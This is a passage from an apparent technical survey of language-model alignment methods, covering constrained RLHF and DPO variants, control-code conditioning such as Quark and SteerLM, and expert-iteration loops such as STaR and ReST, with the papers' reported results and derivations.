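Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final, third-round model's. Dai and colleagues also converted pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated side is more likely to win. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness when people were the judges, and 245 and 268 when GPT-4 was. On the usual Elo scale, the gains from human judges mean the final model would beat Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

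These figures don't show how much the limit itself contributed. The final model also benefited from three rounds of fresh labels and prompts chosen to expose its weaknesses, which might have improved a model trained on a single score too. The evaluation prompts targeted the 14 categories of harm and included a tenth of the red-team prompts, so 2.45% isn't an estimate for everyday use.

Two comparisons come closer to testing the method. In one, workers gave a single overall preference between the responses from the first round, and the researchers trained a model on those preferences using ordinary RLHF. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. The two methods differ in both their labels and their training objective, so Safe RLHF's larger gain in harmlessness could come from either.

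The other comparison kept the separate reward and cost models but replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF. This is the paper's most direct evidence for setting a limit on harm instead of giving it a fixed weight, though it comes from one small model and an automatic judge.

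The design of the cost model also mattered. When the researchers used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, without the harm comparisons, harmlessness improved far less. The comparisons seem to help because they rank unsafe responses by harm, which gives the policy a direction in which to improve. Without the safe/unsafe labels, there would be no zero from which to measure the limit, and the method would reduce to a fixed penalty. The cost model predicted these labels correctly 95.6% of the time in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two, as the prompts became harder.

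### The same problem without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and a policy, as well as the other components of PPO. DPO can replace reinforcement learning when there is only a reward to maximise, so several groups have tried to extend it to problems that also set a limit on harm. This is difficult because DPO needs preference pairs ranked by the combined score $r - \lambda c$, but labellers compare helpfulness and harm separately.

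| Method | Limit on harm | Models to train | Weight on harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | Reward model, cost model, policy | Adjusted during PPO |
| Constrained DPO | Average cost | Reward model, cost model, policy | Adjusted between DPO runs |
| SafeDPO | No harmful responses at all | Policy | In effect infinite |
| Primal-dual DPO | Average cost | Helpful policy, final policy | Set by hand in most tests, adjusted in one version |

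Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the reward and cost models but replace PPO with DPO. For a given $\lambda$, they score both responses in each existing pair by $r - \lambda c$ and use these scores in the Bradley-Terry model to draw a new preference. They run DPO on the relabelled pairs, estimate the new policy's average cost, and raise or lower $\lambda$ by the amount of the violation. They prove that the best $\lambda$ leads to the best policy within the limit, and that DPO on relabelled data has the right optimum if the data are plentiful and fit the combined score perfectly. The proof works because the objective is concave when the policy can be any distribution over responses, but a neural network can't represent every distribution, and the objective is not generally concave in the network's weights.

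Liu and colleagues then used a reward model and a cost model, with no human raters, to score five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. Ordinary DPO had the highest average reward (6.16) and the highest average cost (12.45). With $\lambda = 0.4$, constrained DPO averaged a reward of 4.26 and a cost of $-0.58$, just inside its limit of zero, though the costs of individual responses varied widely. The first-round Safe RLHF model averaged a reward of only 0.39 and a cost of $-11.64$. The gap in reward doesn't show that DPO solves the constrained problem better than PPO, because the Safe RLHF model was far safer than the limit required and had started from an older base model.

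In *SafeDPO* (2026, first released in May 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues restore the goal that Dai and colleagues had relaxed, that no response should be harmful. In effect, an unsafe response then has a reward of minus infinity, and the ideal policy gives it zero probability. Any safe response therefore ranks above any unsafe one, and the only extra labels the method needs are those marking responses as safe or unsafe. A pair stays as it is if the more helpful response is safe, is reversed if only the less helpful one is safe, and is dropped if both are unsafe. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on the remaining pairs, without a reward model, a cost model, a multiplier or any sampling during training.

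When a pair has one safe and one unsafe response, Kim and colleagues also subtract a margin $\Delta$ from $g$, the gap between the two responses inside the DPO loss. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(g - \Delta)$. They prove that the method has the same ideal solution as the strict constraint, as long as the reference model gives some minimum probability to safe responses for every prompt, and that the margin does not change this solution. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety alignment, calls the margin a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. These claims are compatible. At the ideal solution, $g$ is infinite for a safe and an unsafe response, so subtracting a finite number makes no difference. Real training stops long before that. When $g$ has reached 2, the strength of the push on a pair is $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, without a margin and $\sigma(3)$, or 0.95, with a margin of 5. The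 margin therefore matters a great deal in practice, and a developer has to tune it.

The developer can also no longer choose a level of harm between the reference model's and zero. Kim and colleagues describe their results on a benchmark of about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs as nearly 100% safe, but conservative as a result.

Primal-dual DPO restores the adjustable limit and avoids training separate reward and cost models. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, first train a policy $\pi_r$ by ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons. Its log-ratios to the reference model stand in for the reward. They then solve the formula for the constrained optimum for the cost $c$, and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry model of the harm comparisons. After the reference model cancels, the loss for a pair with a safer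 response $y_s$ and a more harmful one $y_h$ is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_h\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

This is the DPO loss with the safer response as the preferred one, the helpful policy as the reference model, and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. A larger multiplier $\lambda$ lets the final policy move further from the helpful one for the sake of safety. To update $\lambda$, the algorithm samples responses from the new policy, people judge whether each is safe, and the algorithm changes $\lambda$ in proportion to the estimated cost.

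Du and colleagues prove that the final policy approaches both the best achievable objective and the limit as the numbers of updates, safety judgments and preference pairs grow. They assume that the pairs cover the relevant responses and that some policy is strictly within the limit. The second assumption is reasonable because a model can refuse harmful requests. The theorem does not cover policies restricted to the form of a real network, a case they leave for future work.

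The experiments don't fully test the theorem's guarantee. Asking people during training is expensive, so most of the tested versions fix $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. One version adjusts it, using a published cost model instead of asking people. On safety prompts, Du and colleagues report that both versions did worse than the third-round Safe RLHF model, which needed far more memory to train. They also report that their approach clearly beat SafeDPO, but they ran SafeDPO without the extra fine-tuning its designers used.

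It is hard to judge from Du and colleagues' numbers how much adjusting the multiplier helps. They write that less than an hour of adjustment greatly improved the model with $\lambda = 2$. But in their tables, the adjusted model scores $-9.96$ for helpfulness and $-3.05$ for harmlessness at its chosen limit, while the model with $\lambda$ fixed at 3 scores 0.14 and 10.60 on the same test set with the same scoring models.

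### Is a constraint only a penalty under another name?

At the optimum, a limit on harm is equivalent to a penalty on harm with the right weight $\lambda$, so a developer who guessed that weight could do without the limit. The argument for using a limit is that it determines the weight, so the developer doesn't have to guess.

In the four-answer example, where harm is limited to 5%, suppose the search starts at $\lambda = 0$, uses the simple update with $\alpha = 10$, and lets the policy adapt fully each time. Harm begins at 42.7%, which is 37.7 percentage points over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 3.77. Harm then falls to 1.7%, below the limit, so $\lambda$ drops to 3.44 and then to 3.17, with harm at 2.3% and 3.0%. Further updates bring $\lambda$ down to 2.65 and harm up to 5%. If the rewards then change, the same procedure finds the new weight without anyone having to notice that the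 old one no longer works. In a real training run, the policy, the prompts and often the reward model change from round to round, so a weight that was right at the start may not stay right.

Once the search is over, the multiplier also shows how much the objective would improve, per unit of loosening, if the developer loosened the limit slightly. Economists call this a shadow price. At $\lambda = 2.65$, moving the limit from 5% to 6% would raise the objective by a little over 0.025. A developer can therefore choose a limit first and then see how much it reduces helpfulness, instead of choosing a penalty for harm and finding out later how much harm results.

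The objection still partly holds in practice. With perfect optimisation, some fixed weight would have matched Safe RLHF exactly. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights and none did. The right weight may have been between those they tried, or a moving multiplier may help while training is still under way. Their experiment does not distinguish these explanations. A limit is also not always easier to choose than a weight. Du and colleagues tested four limits between 1.4 and 1.6, and the helpfulness score ranged from $-12.3$ to 1.7. Moving the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the score by 5.7 points. They chose 1.495 because it gave a good balance, which is how a developer would tune a penalty weight.

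Part of the trouble is the unit, since an average cost of $-3$ means little to anyone who hasn't studied the cost model that produced it. If the cost is 1 for a response that people judge harmful and 0 for any other, the limit is the largest share of responses allowed to be harmful. People who have never seen the model's training can debate whether that share should be 5% or 0.1%, and they can check whether the model stays within it by counting the harmful responses in a sample.

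## The case for control codes: label every example and ask for the good ones

A developer who sets a limit on harm still needs reinforcement learning, or a substitute, to enforce the limit. With control codes, the developer trains the model by ordinary next-token prediction and changes only the data, labeling each example with how people judged it.

The argument for keeping bad examples is that most of their content is fine. A rude answer about tax law can still be grammatical and get the law right. Deleting it loses that content, but training on it without a label teaches the model to be rude. With labels, the model can learn tax law from both polite and rude answers, and learn to be rude only after the label for bad text.

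### From sources to scores

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained CTRL, the model that gave control codes their name, on text labelled by source. The model had 1.63 billion parameters and 140 GB of training text, and every training sequence began with a code such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or a forum on Reddit. Given the opening words "A knife", the model began a horror story under the code Horror and a four-star product review under Reviews. Web addresses also worked as codes. Changing the year in an invented CNN address about a president meeting a British prime minister from 2007 to 2014 to 2018 changed the leaders in the story from Bush and Blair to Obama and Cameron to Trump and May.

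The codes closest to human feedback were the star ratings on product reviews. The model wrote praise for a hair product when given a rating of 5.0 and a complaint about a flimsy phone case when given 1.0. But the stars record what a customer thought of the product, not how well the review was written. Keskar and colleagues illustrate the codes with samples but do not measure how often they work. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) raises the practical objection that a developer has to build a dataset containing every feature users might want, and the finished model can use only the codes in that dataset.

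Researchers in reinforcement learning arrived at a similar idea in the same year. An ordinary agent often learns to predict how much reward an action will bring. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019) proposed making the reward an input, and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. The agent receives a command to earn a return (total reward) of $d^r$ in the next $d^h$ steps. Its training examples come from hindsight. An episode in which it earned 3 points in 10 steps is a perfect example of how to earn 3 points in 10 steps, even if 3 points is a terrible score. With enough data, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is a ratio of counts,

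$$B(a \mid s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N_a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)},$$

where $N$ counts the stretches of past experience that began in $s$, lasted $d^h$ steps and earned $d^r$, and $N_a$ counts those that began with action $a$. A neural network learns to approximate this ratio, including for commands it has never seen. The agent then receives commands for returns somewhat above the average of its best episodes, adds the results to its data, and trains again. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the best episodes found so far, and warned that the finished agent might no longer obey commands for low returns.

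In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to fixed datasets, using the same kind of network as a language model. They wrote each episode as a sequence $\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots$, where $\hat R_t$ is the total reward still to come, and trained the network to predict the actions. To use the network, they set $\hat R_1$ to the total reward they wanted and subtracted each reward as it arrived. On nine robot-control datasets, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. CQL, a strong reinforcement learning algorithm for fixed data, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation of the whole dataset averaged 46.4.

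Chen and colleagues also tested whether the low-scoring episodes were useful, by comparing Decision Transformer with a model that imitated only the best 10% of the data. On the robot datasets, where data were plentiful, the two models' average scores were within two points of each other. On Atari games, where they used only 1% of the available data, Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on Breakout, against 28.5 for imitating the best 10% and 138.9 for imitating everything. On Pong, the scores were 106.1, 2.5 and 85.2. On Qbert, one of the four games, imitating everything did slightly better than Decision Transformer. So the case for keeping bad examples is strongest when good ones are scarce, as they often are when people have to supply the labels.

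### Quark: sort the samples and ask for the top group

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, brought reward conditioning to language models. The algorithm repeats five steps.

1. The model writes a response to each training prompt. In the first round, this is the original model, $p_0$.
2. A reward function scores the responses, which join a pool with those from earlier rounds.
3. The algorithm sorts the pool by reward and cuts it into $K$ groups of equal size, each with its own token, from $r_1$ for the lowest rewards to $r_K$ for the highest.
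4. The model trains on responses from every group, with the group's token placed before the prompt.
5. The model writes new responses with the top token $r_K$ in its input, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

In the fourth step, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)\right].$$

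The first term is ordinary conditional training. The second is a KL penalty with the two models in the opposite order from RLHF's. This order penalises the trained model for dropping anything the original model would have written, so it should help preserve variety.

Each round raises the standard for the top token. Suppose that $K = 5$, the first round yields $N$ responses, the model learns perfectly, and the KL term is negligible. The second round's $N$ responses then all come from the best fifth of what the original model writes. The pool now holds $2N$ responses, of which $1.2N$ are from that best fifth, but the new top group holds only $0.4N$. A response now has to be in the best third of the best fifth, or roughly the top 1 in 15, to get the top token. Some responses that had the top token in the first round therefore lose it in the second.

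Lu and colleagues started from GPT-2 Large and used classifiers instead of people to score its output. Google's Perspective classifier scored the toxicity of responses to 85,000 prompts chosen because they tend to draw toxic text, and another classifier scored text as positive or negative in sentiment. The baselines included DAPT, which continues GPT-2's training only on text of the desired kind, and GeDi and DExperts, which use extra models to adjust the probabilities of GPT-2's next words during generation. In the table, a prompt counts as toxic if at least one of its 25 continuations is toxic. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, and lower values suggest more fluent writing.

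| Method | Toxic prompts | Perplexity | Positive continuations of negative prompts | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0% | 11.4 |
| DAPT | 36.0% | 31.2 | 14.2% | 30.5 |
| CTRL | not tested | | 18.9% | 43.8 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 36.4% | 25.8 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 43.1% | 15.2 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | 46.6% | 14.5 |

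Quark also ranked first on the opposite task. It cut the share of positive continuations for positive prompts from 99.1% to 27.5%, while CTRL's codes reduced it only to 79.1%.

The human ratings are important because the classifiers that graded these results had also supplied the training rewards. People judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. Against DAPT, they split evenly at 12% each way, although the classifier had found ten times as many prompts that led DAPT to produce toxic text. Part of that discrepancy arises because the classifier measure counts a prompt if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic, whereas people compared individual texts. On story-writing prompts, which Quark had not trained on, people favoured it over DAPT by 16% to 10%. They agreed with the classifier more clearly on sentiment. When the goal was positive text, they found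 Quark's more positive than CTRL's in 46% of pairs and less positive in 12%.

Lu and colleagues then tested what the bad examples contributed by training on the top group alone. The share of prompts that led to toxic text fell further, from 3.5% to 1.4%. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the number of distinct word pairs, relative to the length of the text, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The low-scoring examples evidently kept the writing fluent and varied without making it any less toxic, which fits the claim that models also learn language from bad examples. It is harder to explain why a version trained on the top group with no token had a perplexity of only 14.2 but produced toxic text for 14.6% of prompts. A token that never varies carries no information, so these two versions should have been much more alike.

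Asking for the top token during sampling also mattered a great deal. When all the new samples came from the original model, 18.3% of prompts led to toxic text. Much of Quark's success therefore comes from gathering new data, which Decision Transformer does not do.

### Feedback in words, and in several scores

A language model has to learn what a token such as $r_5$ means, but it has already learned something about the word "good" from pretraining. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, therefore used words as feedback, and also put good and bad answers in the same training text. A training text might contain a question about how to explain neural networks to a six-year-old, then the word "Bad" and a poor answer, then the word "Good" and a better one. The model learns to predict the answers but not the feedback. After training, it receives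 the question and the word "Good". Because the two answers are often similar, the model could predict the second mostly by copying the first, so the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random during training.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and models from the OPT family on data labeled by people. They combined 19,578 comparisons of answers to questions with two larger public sets, one of dialogues and one of summaries. They then hired 75 people to compare the results. For summaries, these people preferred Chain of Hindsight to fine-tuning on good examples alone by 44.0% to 28.2%, and to conditional training with a single code by 42.3% to 29.6%, with ties making up the rest. The similar margins suggest that a single code added only a little to imitating good examples, and that most of the gain came from showing the model both answers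 together.

The wording of the feedback made less difference. Full phrases, such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary", won 15.1% of comparisons against the single words "Good" and "Bad", lost 10.6% and tied the other 74.3%. The researchers made these phrases by filling in templates from ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model could learn from people's own comments. The method also needs a fairly capable model, since it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning at the smallest sizes tested.

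A single label can't distinguish an answer that is accurate but dull from one that is funny but wrong. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore conditions on several attributes at once, such as quality, humour and toxicity. People rate a set of responses on each attribute, and an attribute prediction model learns to reproduce their ratings. That model labels much larger datasets of existing responses, and the language model trains on them with the predicted ratings as control codes. A user can then ask for high quality, no toxicity and as much humour as they like. In an optional further round, according to TechTalks' *Nvidia’s SteerLM could be the successor to RLHF* (2023), the language model writes several responses at the maximum quality setting, the attribute model rates them, and the language model trains on them with those ratings. As in Quark, a response that misses the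 requested quality stays in the data under the rating it received.

Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that a SteerLM model with 43 billion parameters scored 655.75 on the Vicuna benchmark, an automatic evaluation, compared with 646.25 for Guanaco 65B and 612.75 for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RLHF. The models differed in size and data as well as method, so the scores show that SteerLM can produce a competitive model but not how much conditioning contributed. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a larger version that paired a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a 13-billion-parameter attribute model trained to predict nine human ratings. NVIDIA reported that the 70-billion-parameter model scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, an automatically graded test of conversation, the highest score at the time for a commercially usable model trained on open data.

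Asking for an attribute doesn't guarantee that the response will have it. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original SteerLM method never checks whether responses match the requested ratings, and introduces SteerLM 2.0 to fix this. The SteerLM model writes several responses to each prompt, and further training moves it towards the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the requested ratings, using the attribute model to judge the responses. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that in its dialogue experiments, a SteerLM model drifted far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity. The paper used a reimplementation that departed from the original recipe, so the problem may not be with SteerLM itself.

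Work in 2025 and 2026 has returned to written feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges methods by how much they compress a judge's comments, from conditioning on full critiques to reducing a verdict to one number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) conditions on critiques, written by people or by a model acting as judge, such as "functionally correct, efficient, and compact" for a piece of code. Its target has the same formula as the one for the label "good", except that the probability of drawing that comment replaces P(good). *Introspective X Training* (2026) compares conditioning on five quality labels with conditioning on written critiques, and extends both to every stage of training. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses SteerLM as a baseline, comparing a 2.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 361,018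 conversations with SteerLM-style attributes to a model conditioned from pretraining onwards.

### Lucky outcomes and missing scores

Conditioning on a high score selects whatever received high scores in the data, which can be answers that scored well by luck. Suppose a model gives a careful answer half the time and a risky joke the other half. Every judge gives the careful answer 9 out of 10. One judge in ten gives the joke 10 and the others give it 0, so it averages 1. Only jokes score 10 in the training data, so a model that learns the data perfectly will always tell the joke when asked for a 10, and its average score will fall from 5 to 1. Asking for a 9 would have produced the careful answer every time. Reinforcement learning avoids this mistake because it maximises the average score.

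The example adapts one by Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, who worked out when conditioning on a return is safe. Take a task of $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest probability that a step turns out differently from its usual result. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest probability, over all starting points, that an episode in the data earns exactly the requested return. If the request also falls by each reward received, the average return comes short of the request by at most

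$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

With no randomness, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model achieves the requested return if it has unlimited data and the data contain that return for every starting point. With randomness, a rare return makes $1/\alpha$ large, and the guarantee soon becomes useless. In the joke example, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the bound is 2.2 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

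Luck is not a problem in a single-turn text task when the score depends only on the prompt and the response. The only randomness is in how the model samples tokens, and a classifier gives the same text the same score every time. Quark meets this condition, and so does SteerLM when its attribute model supplies the ratings. Raw human ratings do not, because another judge might have scored the same response differently. Averaging the ratings of several judges, or training a model to predict their average, removes most of the luck. Luck returns in conversations and tasks with tools, where a response may score highly because the user was in a good mood or a search happened to return the right page.

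Luck does less damage when there are only two labels. Suppose judges approve of the careful answer 90% of the time and the joke 10% of the time, but the model tells the joke nine times out of ten. Conditioning on "good" makes the two equally likely, because $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$. This is far from the best policy, but it raises the average approval rate from 18% to 50%. With two labels, conditioning on "good" can never lower the approval rate, because it scales each response's probability in proportion to its chance of approval.

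Missing scores are a problem even without luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with no randomness in which a model needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps, before conditioning leads it to the better first action. For 20 steps, that is about ten billion episodes. The model needs so many because each label covers a whole episode, so a good start followed by a poor finish counts as a poor episode. Algorithms based on dynamic programming, which estimate the value of each intermediate state, can join the good start of one episode to the good finish of another, which researchers call stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't do this in general. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this inability the "central limitation" of Decision Transformer and related methods.

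Their experiments support this. Dynamic programming did better on most of the benchmark datasets they tried, especially when a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze using data from erratic attempts. Decision Transformer did best on a small set of human demonstrations of handling a pen, which were already good but left room for improvement.

Quark partly avoids the problem of missing scores, because its top group always holds a fifth of the pool, however low the scores are. But the theorem requires the data to contain the requested score for every starting point, which in a text task means every prompt. Quark sorts the responses to all prompts together, so a prompt that tends to draw abusive responses may have none in the top group. The model then has to infer what a good response would be from the responses to other prompts. New samples drawn under the top token show whether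 it has succeeded, and any good ones become training examples for the next round.

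## The case for expert iteration: sample, select and imitate

Like Quark, expert iteration works in rounds, but it omits Quark's tokens and trains the model only on the responses that a judge selects.

If a model writes 16 responses to a question and a judge picks the best, the result will usually be better than a single response from the same model. Answering every user this way would take 16 times as much computation, but a developer can do it once to produce training examples. A model that learns to imitate those examples well can then write a response of roughly the same quality in one attempt. The best of 16 responses from the improved model should be better still, so the developer can repeat the process. Each round uses the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning.

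### Tree search as the first expert

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The apprentice is a neural network that takes a position as input and immediately outputs a move. The expert is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of games from the position and tries moves more often if they have done well so far.

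In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches for a good move in each one, and a new apprentice learns to predict the expert's moves. The expert then improves too, because its search uses the new apprentice's predictions to decide which moves to explore first.

After training on several hundred thousand of the expert's moves, the first apprentice played about as well as the search it had imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Search guided by this apprentice beat plain search in 97% of games, whereas doubling the number of simulations in plain search gave a win rate of only 56%. The apprentice and search together were therefore far stronger than either alone, so the next apprentice can improve by imitating the combination.

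The final program started with no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules. It won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. Anthony and colleagues also found that the program improved steadily in every round of training, with little variation between runs. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, used an independently developed version of the same algorithm.

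Another of their experiments compared an apprentice that learned only which move the search chose with one that learned how often the search had tried each move. The two predicted the chosen move equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games between them. It had learned which moves were nearly as good as the best one, so its mistakes were less serious. A language model that trains only on the best response gets no such information about the other responses.

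### From search to sampling

In language models, repeated sampling usually takes the place of tree search. The loop is as follows.

1. Start with a model $\pi_0$ and a set of prompts.
2. Draw $n$ responses to each prompt $x$ from the current model $\pi_k$.
3. Have a judge score every response.
4. Keep the responses that pass, or the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
5. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses. The result is $\pi_{k+1}$.
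6. Return to step 2, and stop when performance on held-out prompts no longer improves.

Keeping the data fixed within a round has practical advantages. *RAFT* (*Reward rAnked FineTuning*, 2023) keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt. According to the paper, sampling and training can run separately, which needs less GPU memory than PPO, and the samples can come from any source. A developer can also inspect the selected responses before training and remove any that scored well by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

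But sampling is a weaker expert than tree search. In Hex, the rules determine the winner without error, but a judge of text can be wrong. Search can also find strong moves that the apprentice would hardly ever propose, whereas sampling returns only what the model already writes. For best-of-$n$, we can calculate how far the selected responses can depart from the model's usual output.

### How far selection can move the model

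Suppose that no two responses have the same score, and let $u$ be the share of the model's own responses that score lower than a given one. For a single random response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ responses can be the winner and the other $n-1$ all have to score lower. Selection therefore multiplies a response's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, which is never more than $n$. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this factor:

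$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(n\,u^{n-1}\right)\right] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the winner. If some responses have the same score, the divergence is smaller, so the formula is an upper bound.

In the earlier four-answer example, the bound on the divergence for best-of-4 is 0.64 and the true value is 0.59. The average reward rises to 2.08, and the harmful answer D is selected 34% of the time. RLHF with $\beta = 1$ has the same average reward and a divergence of 0.54, the lowest possible for that reward. By this measure, best-of-$n$ is nearly as efficient as the RLHF target, and it has no penalty weight to set.

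Because of the logarithm, extra samples become less and less useful within a round. Going from 16 samples to 64 takes four times as much compute and raises the bound by only 1.34. Repeating the loop takes much less compute. If the model imitates perfectly and the reward model doesn't change, each response in the second round is as good as the best of $n$ original ones. The best of $n$ such responses is then equivalent to the best of $n^2$ original ones, and a third round makes it $n^3$.

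| Samples per prompt in each round | Bound on KL after one round | Bound on KL after three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.32 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 11.48 |

Three rounds of 16 samples use 48 samples per prompt but would ideally match the best of 4,096. Real training falls short because imitation is imperfect and the best responses may never appear. By the same arithmetic, repeated selection can quickly move a model far from its starting point, since the basic loop has no KL penalty.

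### Four versions of the loop

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the loop to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason step by step before answering. GPT-J received about ten worked examples, then wrote one piece of reasoning and an answer for each training question. The researchers checked the answers against an answer key, fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that had led to correct ones, and repeated the process.

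This loop stalls when the model can't solve any new problems, because it learns nothing from the ones it fails. STaR therefore adds a step that Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, in which the model retries each failed problem with the correct answer as a hint. If the model then writes reasoning that reaches the answer, the reasoning goes into the training set without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.

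On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J answered 36.6% correctly from worked examples alone. The loop raised this to 68.8%, and adding rationalization raised it to 72.5%. GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly, without reasoning, scored 60.0%, and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% with the same kind of fine-tuning. On school mathematics problems, the loop raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1%, and rationalization added only 0.6 points.

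A correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound, especially when a guess has a one-in-five chance of being right. On questions that both models had answered correctly, 20 crowdworkers in a small test were 30% more likely to rank STaR's reasoning above the original model's than below it. The loop also needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the start, and GPT-2 could not start the loop even on addition.

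ReST (Reinforced Self-Training; Gulcehre and colleagues, 2023) samples a batch of responses, gives each a numerical score, and fine-tunes the model on those above a threshold. It then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on the same batch before drawing new samples. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplifies ReST for tasks where a response scores 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect, so any threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same responses. This version is called ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting statistical models with unobserved variables.

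In the EM reading, $O = 1$ means that a response succeeds, and the aim is to raise $\log P(O=1 \mid x)$, the logarithm of the model's chance of success on a prompt. For any distribution $q$ over responses,

$$\log P(O=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log P(O=1 \mid x, y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

The E-step fixes the model and finds the $q$ that maximizes the right-hand side. This is $q(y) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,P(O=1 \mid x, y)$, the distribution of responses that pass the filter, so sampling and then filtering draws from $q$. The M-step fixes $q$ and adjusts the model to reduce the KL term, which is the same as supervised fine-tuning on those draws. An exact E-step makes the two sides equal, and the M-step can then only raise the right-hand side, so the log chance of success, averaged over the training prompts, never falls. This guarantee assumes exact steps and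 doesn't cover prompts outside the training set.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems with known answers and 2,342 programming problems with automatic tests. Test accuracy in mathematics rose by 6.34 points for the largest model and 5.94 for a smaller one. The largest model reached 41.9% after three rounds, against 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. Repetition therefore helped even though the judge only distinguished correct from incorrect, which means the ideal target stayed the same between rounds. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round made test results worse, although accuracy on the training problems kept rising. The researchers suspect overfitting to the smaller set of problems.

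They also fine-tuned two copies of the largest model on solutions to the same set of about 5,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained on one human-written solution to each problem, and the other on one correct solution that the model itself had written. The second copy did better. They suggest that the model's own solutions are closer to what it would write anyway, so imitating them requires less change. If this holds more widely, a model can learn more from having its work judged than from being shown how to do the task, provided that the judge is as reliable as an answer key.

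The versions also differ in whether each round fine-tunes the original model or the model from the previous round. Starting from the original each time stops the errors of earlier fine-tuning from building up. Singh and colleagues found that the two options gave similar results on the programming problems, but starting from the original led to much better results on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark.

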